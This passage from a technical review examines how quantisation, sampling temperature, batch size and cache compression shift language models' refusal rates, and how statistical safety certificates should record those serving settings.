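| 3 to 4 | 0 points | −2.9 points |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | +100 points | +24 points |

Sampling reduces the effect of a reversed near tie, whether quantisation or a change of batch reversed it. Quantisation could therefore have a smaller effect at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 on prompts with many near ties, but it could have a larger effect on prompts that the model refuses firmly.

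A single prompt can show opposite interactions on different scales. In the example where the lead falls from 4 to 3, the rate at temperature 0.5 is 0.03% before quantisation and 0.25% after. Adding the effects of quantisation and temperature in percentage points predicts a rate of 2.0% for the 4-bit model at temperature 1, while multiplying the odds predicts 11.9%. The actual rate is 4.7%, so the interaction is positive on the percentage-point scale and negative on the odds scale.

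There is some evidence that margins shrink. Kaya describes a 2026 study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, which found that quantisation reduces decision margins instead of adding random noise. The study also found that quantisation affects some kinds of decision more than others. Kaya also cites Razan and Shivam, who found that the refusals a model loses at 4 bits are those that were weakest at full precision.

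These findings are compatible with Patodiya's result that quantisation hardly increased the number of near ties in tool-use tasks. A margin that falls from 4 to 3 is still far from a tie. This drop would not make a greedy answer more sensitive to rounding differences between batches, but it would matter when the server samples.

### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested quantisation and temperature together in a factorial design, which covers the combinations of the chosen settings instead of changing one at a time. They ran nine models from six families in FP16, INT8 and INT4, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six language models judged about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations, or about 2,000 per configuration.

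In seven of the nine models, quantisation to INT4 alone did not raise the rate of harmful compliance. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature mainly affected the stability of decisions. At temperature 1, the study's measure of instability reached 53.0% in the worst case, even though the average rate of harmful compliance changed only modestly. This fits Larsen's result that sampling changes many labels in both directions.

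Quantisation and temperature did not consistently make each other's effects worse. The study's interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and the combined effect was mostly sub-additive, meaning smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A sub-additive combination can still be worse than either change alone, so this doesn't mean a high temperature protects a quantised model. For example, quantisation might add 18 points, temperature 10, and the two together 22.

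Small interactions are hard to measure even with this much data. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate from 2,000 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.7 points. An interaction combines four such estimates, which doubles the standard error to about 1.3 points and gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. Repeated answers to the same request are not independent, so the uncertainty for any one model could be larger. The 2.9-point effect in the example above would be barely detectable, even if every request behaved that way.

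In this design, the INT8 versions used GPTQ and the INT4 versions used AWQ, so a difference between them could come from either the number of bits or the method. Prasad and Pal's reassuring results for AWQ contrast with Kadadekar's, where three of five AWQ versions lost many refusals without losing quality. Neither study can replace a test of the version that an operator will serve.

Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation can be reasonable for models that refuse reliably at full precision. They recommend that anyone making safety claims about higher temperatures report both the average rate and how stable the answers are across several samples.

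*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that effects did not simply add up, in this case for a different kind of attack. Raising the temperature alone made harmful requests succeed more often. Adding random changes to the prompt tended to lower the success rate, though deleting characters raised it further in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The study found that quantisation affected safety more than sampling did. W8A8 preserved safety, while W4A16 tended to reduce it.

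### Repeated samples from a 4-bit model

Kaya reran the prefilled test on two models at a temperature of 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. The table shows how often two sampled answers to the same request had different labels.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the 16-bit model | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run | 18.1% | 19.4% |

The differences between the rows, 3.0 and 0.5 points, are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the labels that change when the two formats are compared under sampling would therefore have changed without quantisation. Under greedy decoding, going from 16 to 4 bits changed about 18% of the labels in both models, roughly as many as changed between two sampled runs of the 16-bit model.

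Running each version three times gave a more sensitive measure. If a model complies with a request in a share p of draws, the variance of its label is p(1 − p), and two draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For Qwen2.5-3B, the average variance rose from 0.075 at 16 bits to 0.103 at 4 bits, a statistically significant increase that raised disagreement from about 15% to 21%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the variance rose from 0.091 to 0.101, which was not statistically significant.

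The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B was therefore less predictable under sampling as well as more harmful under greedy decoding. Both effects may occur because rounding makes compliance more likely. If it raises the chance of compliance on one request from 2% to 20%, for example, the variance for that request rises from 0.02 to 0.16. Kaya doesn't give the rate of harmful answers at temperature 0.7, so this comparison doesn't show whether the 6.2-point shift grows or shrinks with temperature.

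The sampling settings also kept the test from detecting a small increase in the chance of an unlikely token, though it could detect changes near a tie. When two tokens are plausible and top-p is 0.8, the server never draws the weaker one if the lead is above about 1.4, or above about 1.0 if the server applies temperature before top-p. A refusal whose lead fell from 4 to 3 would therefore look the same in both formats.

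*Q-resafe* (2025) tests quantised models under a wider range of settings. One procedure generates 49 answers to each request, using different values of temperature, top-p and top-k. In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat refused at temperature 0.9 but gave a harmful answer at 0.7. Two single answers could differ by chance, so the example doesn't prove that the lower temperature caused the harmful answer. Testing many settings makes a rare harmful answer more likely to appear, but combining all 49 answers into one score hides the separate effect of temperature.

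### Simultaneous requests are not always a batch

*Technical Report 138 v2* tests quantisation under server load at temperature 0. It runs the three models from Study A in three GGUF formats on Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, and sends one, four or eight requests at a time. Each combination answered the same 55 prompts from AdvBench and the jailbreak set. The table shows how many answers the pattern matcher scored as safe.

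| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54 | 53 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53 | 55 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 42 | 11 |

These totals were identical at all three levels of load. In the report's analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions, quantisation had a significant effect in all three models. The p-value was 1.0000 for load and for the interaction between load and quantisation.

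The significant result for quantisation comes almost entirely from Q2_K. Between Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, the total changed by only one or two prompts in each model, and in Llama-3.2-3B it rose. The analysis counts each prompt three times, once per level of load, although the totals were the same at every level. Counting each prompt once would reduce the test statistic to a third of its value, but all three results would still be significant.

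The size of the drop at Q2_K is less certain. A second language model agreed with the pattern matcher on 92.7% of answers at Q8_0 but only 55.8% at Q2_K. An automatic scorer developed on normal answers may not work well on those of a badly degraded model.

The result for load provides little evidence about batch size, because simultaneous requests don't always share a forward pass. *Technical Report 138 v2* states that Ollama probably handled one request at a time while the others waited in a queue, but does not confirm this. If so, every request ran at a batch size of 1, with the same arithmetic as a request sent alone.

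The scores support that explanation. In the same project's FP16 test on vLLM, batching changed 5 of 825 labels on the two refusal sets. At that rate, batching would have changed about six labels in the Ollama test's 990 comparisons with a request sent alone. A few changes might have cancelled out in the totals, and the two programs use different kernels, but the totals within each of the nine sets were identical, as they would be if Ollama had queued the requests.

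The p-value of 1.0000 means only that the average scores did not vary with load. It is not unusually strong evidence that an interaction is absent, yet the report marks the idea of a major interaction as refuted. The data support only the narrower conclusion that, on this Ollama installation, sending up to eight requests at once did not change the refusal totals of these small models in any of the three formats.

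Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a summary of earlier work in the same project, is more cautious. It adds the separate effects of quantisation and simultaneous requests, but states that nobody had validated the assumption that they are independent. The Ollama test doesn't validate that assumption for servers such as vLLM, which do compute simultaneous requests together.

### Quantisation, temperature and batch size together

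None of the studies reviewed here varied all three settings. Prasad and Pal varied quantisation and temperature, and the Ollama test varied quantisation and load. According to Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, all of the project's later tests of batching and quantisation ran at temperature 0, on models of at most 14.8 billion parameters. Larsen tested several temperatures in batches of 32 but did not change the batch size or the number format.

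Comparing labels would be an inefficient way to test quantisation, temperature and server load together. In Kaya's prefilled test, two samples from the same 16-bit model disagreed on 15% to 19% of requests. The batching studies found changes in about 0.5% of safety labels before hand review, and fewer after it. At a temperature of 0.7, random variation between samples would hide an effect that small unless the test were very large.

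A tester could avoid random draws by recording logits. The server would process the same harmful requests alone and in a confirmed batch of 8, with 16-bit weights and again with 4-bit weights, giving four sets of logits for the answer's first token. The softmax formula then gives the probability of a refusal opening at any temperature, so one experiment could measure how batch size, quantisation and temperature combine. Prefilling the first few tokens of a refusal would extend the test to later points where the model might switch to complying. The test would still not cover whole answers, which can open with a refusal and then comply.

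## Which serving settings a safety certificate has to state

"Safety certificate" is a research term for a statistical result that a developer or researcher reports, not a legal term for a regulator's approval.

Let h(c) be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt drawn at random from a stated collection when the server uses configuration c. The certificate states, at a stated confidence level, that h(c) ≤ b. This bound applies to that collection of prompts, the model's weights and that configuration, so an operator who changes any of them needs a reason to think the bound still holds.

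### A bound for one configuration

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent prompts, runs each one once and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.10%

This is the zero-count case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for proportions. Two harmful answers would raise the bound to 0.21%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. It gives an upper bound of 0.12% for zero harmful answers in 3,000, so a certificate has to state which version it uses.

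The calculation requires 3,000 different prompts. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts also make 3,000 answers, but if the model nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, they contain little more information than 300 answers, for which the bound is 0.99%.

The bound also depends on the share of harmful answers the judge detects. If it detects only 80%, finding none in 3,000 answers gives an upper bound on the true rate of 0.10% / 0.8, or about 0.125%.

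### Carrying the bound over to another configuration

A bound for configuration c also holds for a new configuration c′ if both give identical outputs. Batch-invariant kernels can keep outputs identical across batch sizes, as long as the tester used them too. Otherwise, someone has to test c′ or find a limit on how much worse it can be than c.

Paired labels can provide such a limit. Let f be the probability that a prompt gets a safe answer under c and a harmful one under c′, and let g be the probability of the reverse. Every harmful answer under c′ is either harmful under c as well or newly harmful, so

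h(c′) = h(c) + f − g ≤ h(c) + f

*SafeStart* (2026) provides data for a worked example. It tests mixture-of-experts models when the server saves time by sending each token to fewer experts. The table gives the results for one set of plainly worded harmful requests, converted from percentages into counts out of 472. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

| Experts per token | Harmful answers | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe | Limit from the inequality |
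|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 6 | | | |
| 8 (second run) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 (1.5%) |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 (1.5%) |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 14 (3.0%) |
| 2 | 149 | 147 | 4 | 153 (32.4%) |

Reducing the number of active experts from eight to six changed no more labels than running the same setting twice. With two active experts, the rate of answers labelled harmful rose from 1.3% to 31.6%, although 67 of the 147 answers newly labelled harmful were degenerate text. With a second classifier, from HarmBench, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points. A certificate therefore has to state both the number of active experts and the classifier used to judge the answers.

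For batch size, an illustrative value of f is 0.16%, the rate at which batching changed safety labels in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, after Kadadekar corrected it by hand. Adding it to the bound of 0.10% gives

h(c′) ≤ 0.10% + 0.16% = 0.26%

The 0.16% includes flips in both directions, so f could be lower. But the 0.16% is an estimate with no allowance for error, so the total of 0.26% is not yet a 95% bound.

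### Sample sizes for measuring flips

If 0.16% of prompts flip, a tester needs about 1,900 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,871

With 200 prompts the chance is only 27%. A small test that finds no flips therefore says little about an effect of this size.

A proper bound on h(c′) has to allow for error in both the measured rate of harmful answers under c and the measured rate of safe-to-harmful flips. Suppose the tester finds no harmful answers under c in 3,000 prompts and no flips in another 3,000. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each result gives two bounds of about 0.123%, which add up to about 0.25%.

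Testing c′ directly gives a tighter bound than the inequality, and counting flips already requires running the prompts under c′. If none of 3,000 answers under c′ is harmful, the bound for c′ is 0.10%. The inequality is useful mainly when a limit on f comes from elsewhere, such as an earlier study of the same model and server.

Under greedy decoding, the tester can save work by comparing texts first. An answer with identical text under c and c′ keeps its label, so the judge only has to label the answers that changed. In the first seven models of Kadadekar's Study B, batching changed the text of 6% to 25% of answers. At those rates, the judge would have to label 180 to 750 of the 3,000 answers.

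### When flips cancel

One view is that a certificate need not account for most flips, because it concerns an overall rate and flips in opposite directions leave that rate almost unchanged. In Kaya's 8-bit models, for example, up to a tenth of the labels changed without a significant net shift. In such cases the inequality is too pessimistic, because it adds the new harmful answers without subtracting the ones that disappeared.

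This is a good argument for an operator who wants to know how many harmful answers to expect across a large amount of traffic. It fails if the certificate covers particular prompts. For example, if a developer promises that a model refuses every request on a list of especially dangerous ones, a single flip towards compliance breaks that promise, even if another prompt on the list flips the other way.

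Flips that cancel out in the total also matter if someone can try several configurations. In the *SafeStart* example, the model gave harmful answers to six prompts with eight experts and to six prompts with six experts, but only five prompts were in both groups. A person who could use both settings would get harmful answers to seven prompts. Users can't normally choose the number of experts or the batch size, but they can resend a request when the server load is different.

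A tester can cover several serving configurations with one bound by running the same prompts in each and counting the prompts that get a harmful answer in at least one. If none of 3,000 prompts gets a harmful answer in any of 12 configurations, the 95% upper bound on this combined rate is 0.10%. The same bound holds for each configuration alone and for someone who tries a prompt once in all 12, with no correction for multiple tests.

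### Temperature needs a fixed value or a tested range

Changing the temperature changes the probability of nearly every answer, so a result at temperature 0 places no useful limit on the rate of harmful answers at temperature 1. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

A developer can certify one temperature and have the server reject requests for any other. If clients may choose a temperature between 0 and 1, the developer has to test across that range. Testing only the highest value isn't enough, because in Larsen's study full compliance was least common at temperature 1. The developer also has to either fix top-p and top-k or test across the ranges clients may choose.

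*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows how badly a statistical guarantee can fail when these settings change. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers to each question and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It uses sample questions to find a probability threshold, and leaves out answers to which the model assigns a lower probability.

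Suppose the set includes only answers with a probability of at least 20%, and the correct answer's logit is 2 below that of the only other plausible answer. The correct answer has a probability of 27% at temperature 2, so the set includes it, but only 1.8% at temperature 0.5, so the set leaves it out. A threshold that includes enough correct answers at one temperature can therefore exclude too many at another.

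Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in 12 configurations, covering three number formats and four temperatures. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, when the models ran in a 4-bit format at temperature 0.5. The target was for the sets to contain it 90% of the time.

| Configuration used to find the threshold | Sets with the correct answer |
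|---|---|
| The same one | 90.2% |
| All 12 pooled | 68.6% |
| A different one, average | 63.9% |
| A different one, worst case | 50.8% |

The size of the error varied widely between models and datasets, and sometimes the sets contained the correct answer more often than guaranteed. The study found no ordering of configurations that predicted how severe the failure would be. It measured correct answers rather than harm, but a bound on harmful answers depends in the same way on the model's output probabilities.

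### When the configuration varies with traffic

An operator can fix the temperature but can't fix the batch size without losing throughput. Doula and Mühlhäuser ask researchers to state whether a guarantee assumes one known configuration, a stable mixture of configurations, or an unknown one, and a safety certificate has to state this too.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.05% of prompts in batches of up to 8 and to 0.25% in larger ones. If 90% of the test traffic runs in small batches, the overall rate is 0.07%. If only 50% of the production traffic runs in small batches, the rate is 0.15%. A certificate based on the test's mix of batch sizes would be wrong in production, even though the server's settings haven't changed.

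Using the highest bound among the tested configurations, 0.25% in this example, would cover any mixture of them, but it would make a weaker claim about harmful answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested the equivalent method for conformal prediction, which computes a threshold for each configuration and uses the most cautious one. It restored the 90% target in nearly all cases, but the answer sets were larger and so less informative.

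### Existing certificates for harmful output

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt at a stated temperature and top-k. Their method searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches on which the model's internal activations resemble those of harmful answers, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability may be higher because the search can miss harmful answers.

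For one request about making an explosive, the lower bound on Llama-3.2-3B's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 0.8, both with top-k at 10. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds of 3.8% and 4.9%. A lower bound above zero disproves a claim that the model can never produce the harmful answer, but only an upper bound can support a safety certificate, and the upper bounds here are much looser.

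These bounds also assume that the safety check is correct. In three of the four experiments, the check counted an answer as harmful if the answer contained one of three listed terms, so it would miss harmful answers that used none of them.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the average risk over a collection of prompts and can certify several configurations together. A guardrail model checks each part of an answer as the server generates it. If the guardrail finds a part too risky, the server goes back and samples it again. A configuration is a set of thresholds for this process, such as the one that determines how readily the server goes back. It doesn't include the batch size or number format.

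Kang and colleagues certify a set of configurations by testing each one and dividing the permitted chance of error among the tests. With 12 configurations and a total permitted error of 5%, each test is allowed 0.42%. Zero harmful answers in 3,000 would then give an upper bound of 0.18% on each configuration's rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.10% if only one configuration were tested. This method is useful when some configurations do produce harmful answers and the developer wants to find those that meet the limit.

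In the experiments on Llama-3.1 models, every certified configuration stayed below the chosen limit, but that limit was 10%, a hundred times the 0.10% in the example above. The guardrail model also defines the risk, so the certificate doesn't cover harmful answers that the guardrail misses.

### Certificates for numerical error

Other certificates bound the error from compressing the KV cache. *WitCert* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much compression can change the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens. The measure of change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Each bound covers one attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations) in one layer, for one generated token. For some 1-bit and 2-bit methods the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, because total variation can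 never be higher than 1.

Wei and colleagues tested a version of the bound for an 8-bit cache on 1,000 requests and found no violations. When no violations are observed in n requests, the rule of three approximates the upper limit on the violation rate as 3/n, which here is 0.3%. This figure describes how often the estimate of numerical error is wrong, not how often the model gives harmful answers, so it isn't a safety certificate.

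*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a server that keeps a compressed cache on the GPU and the 16-bit original in system memory. The server estimates the error at each step and can return to the 16-bit values when the error is too large. Calver makes no claim about the quality of the model's final answers. The error bound covers the difference between a compressed cache and a 16-bit cache in the same kernel, but not the differences between kernels that cause batch effects.

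A bound on numerical error would limit harm if it also bounded the total variation between the complete answers under c and c′, because the harmful rate could rise by no more than that amount. Wei and Liu (2026), in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, come closest to this. They measured a median total variation of 0.118 in the served output over eight requests to a DeepSeek model. Their two useful upper bounds had medians of 0.159 and 0.230, but they calculated both afterwards from the exact and compressed logits.

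If the total variation of 0.118 applied to complete answers, a bound of 0.10% on harmful answers would rise to 11.9%. The actual rise would probably be much smaller, because this calculation assumes that every change makes a safe answer harmful. But guaranteeing a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points over a 300-token answer by adding up the changes at each token would require an average total variation of at most about 0.00033% per token.

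| Source | What it bounds | Bound on harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Probability of a harmful answer to one prompt at a stated temperature and top-k | Yes, for that prompt |
| Kang and colleagues | Average risk over a prompt collection, for one or more sets of thresholds | Yes, as scored by the guardrail |
| Wei and colleagues | Change in attention from a compressed cache | No |
| Calver | Error in the output of one attention head at one step | No |
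| Wei and Liu | Change in served output from compression | Only indirectly, and too loosely for a 0.1% claim |

### What current reports disclose

Papers differ in how fully they describe the server. The results tables in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* give the temperature, top-k and token budget for each bound, but not the batch size or number format. The details Kadadekar gives for Study D, including the GPU, the number format and the versions of three software packages, are enough to rebuild most of the server.

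Public benchmarks also need information about serving settings. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which grades how safely AI systems respond to hazardous prompts. The report on version 1.0, *AILuminate* (2025), defines the benchmark's scope by application context, hazard category, interaction model and locale. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, of which 12,000 are public for practice and 12,000 are private.

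An AILuminate grade applies to a particular "system-under-test" rather than to a set of weights. Two companies that serve the same open model at different precisions run different systems. A company that wants to rely on another's grade would need to know the serving settings used in the test.

### The record of settings

The table lists what a certificate should record and gives a hypothetical example. The example uses the hardware and software from Kadadekar's Study D, but its prompts, judge and result are invented.

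| Field | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two 4-bit versions of one model can refuse differently | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FP16, with a hash of the file |
| Activation and KV-cache formats | A compressed cache can remove refusals even with 16-bit weights | FP16 for both |
| Active experts | Using fewer can make harmful answers more common | Not applicable |
| Hardware and software | Different GPUs and versions use different kernels | One H100 80 GB; vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0, Triton 3.6.0 |
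| Kernel mode | It determines whether batch size affects the output | Batch-invariant mode on |
| Batch sizes | Traffic can differ between the test and production | 1 to 32 in the test, maximum 32 |
| Prefix reuse | Earlier requests can change the arithmetic | Off |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k change the distribution of answers | Temperature 0, clients can't change it |
| Length limits | Harmful content may appear late in an answer | 2,048 tokens for prompt and answer together |
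| Instructions and reasoning mode | Both can change behaviour with the same weights | Fixed system prompt and date, no reasoning mode |
| Prompts | The bound applies only to this kind of request | 3,000 independent draws from a named collection |
| Judge | Different judges give different rates | Named model and version, temperature 0, all flagged answers and 300 others checked by hand |
| Result | The same count can give several bounds | 0 harmful answers, one-sided 95% bound of 0.10% |

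Reasoning mode is a recent addition to such lists. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, which changes how the model answers without changing its weights. The study labels the reasoning and the final answer separately, so a certificate for a reasoning model should also state which of the two the judge read. The study also warns that rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable.

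*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) recommends publishing a "Judge Card" that includes the judge's jitter, meaning how much its labels vary between runs. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two configurations comes from the model or the judge.

The record also shows which later changes require a new test. For the server in the example:

| Change | What the operator needs to do |
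|---|---|
| Maximum batch size from 32 to 64 | Check on a sample that outputs stay identical. If they do, the bound still holds |
| Batch-invariant mode off | Test at the batch sizes in use, or add a limit on safe-to-harmful flips |
| New GPU type or vLLM version | Rerun the prompts and judge the answers whose text changed |
| Temperature from 0 to 0.7 | Run a new test at 0.7 |
| 4-bit weights | Run a new test on the exact file that the server will load |
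| A different kind of prompt | Draw a new sample and issue a new certificate |

A check of answer quality can't replace any of these tests. Kadadekar recommends requiring separate quality and safety tests, so that a model with a good quality score still has to be tested for safety. He adds that a low result on his warning score for lost refusals is not enough to certify a version as safe.
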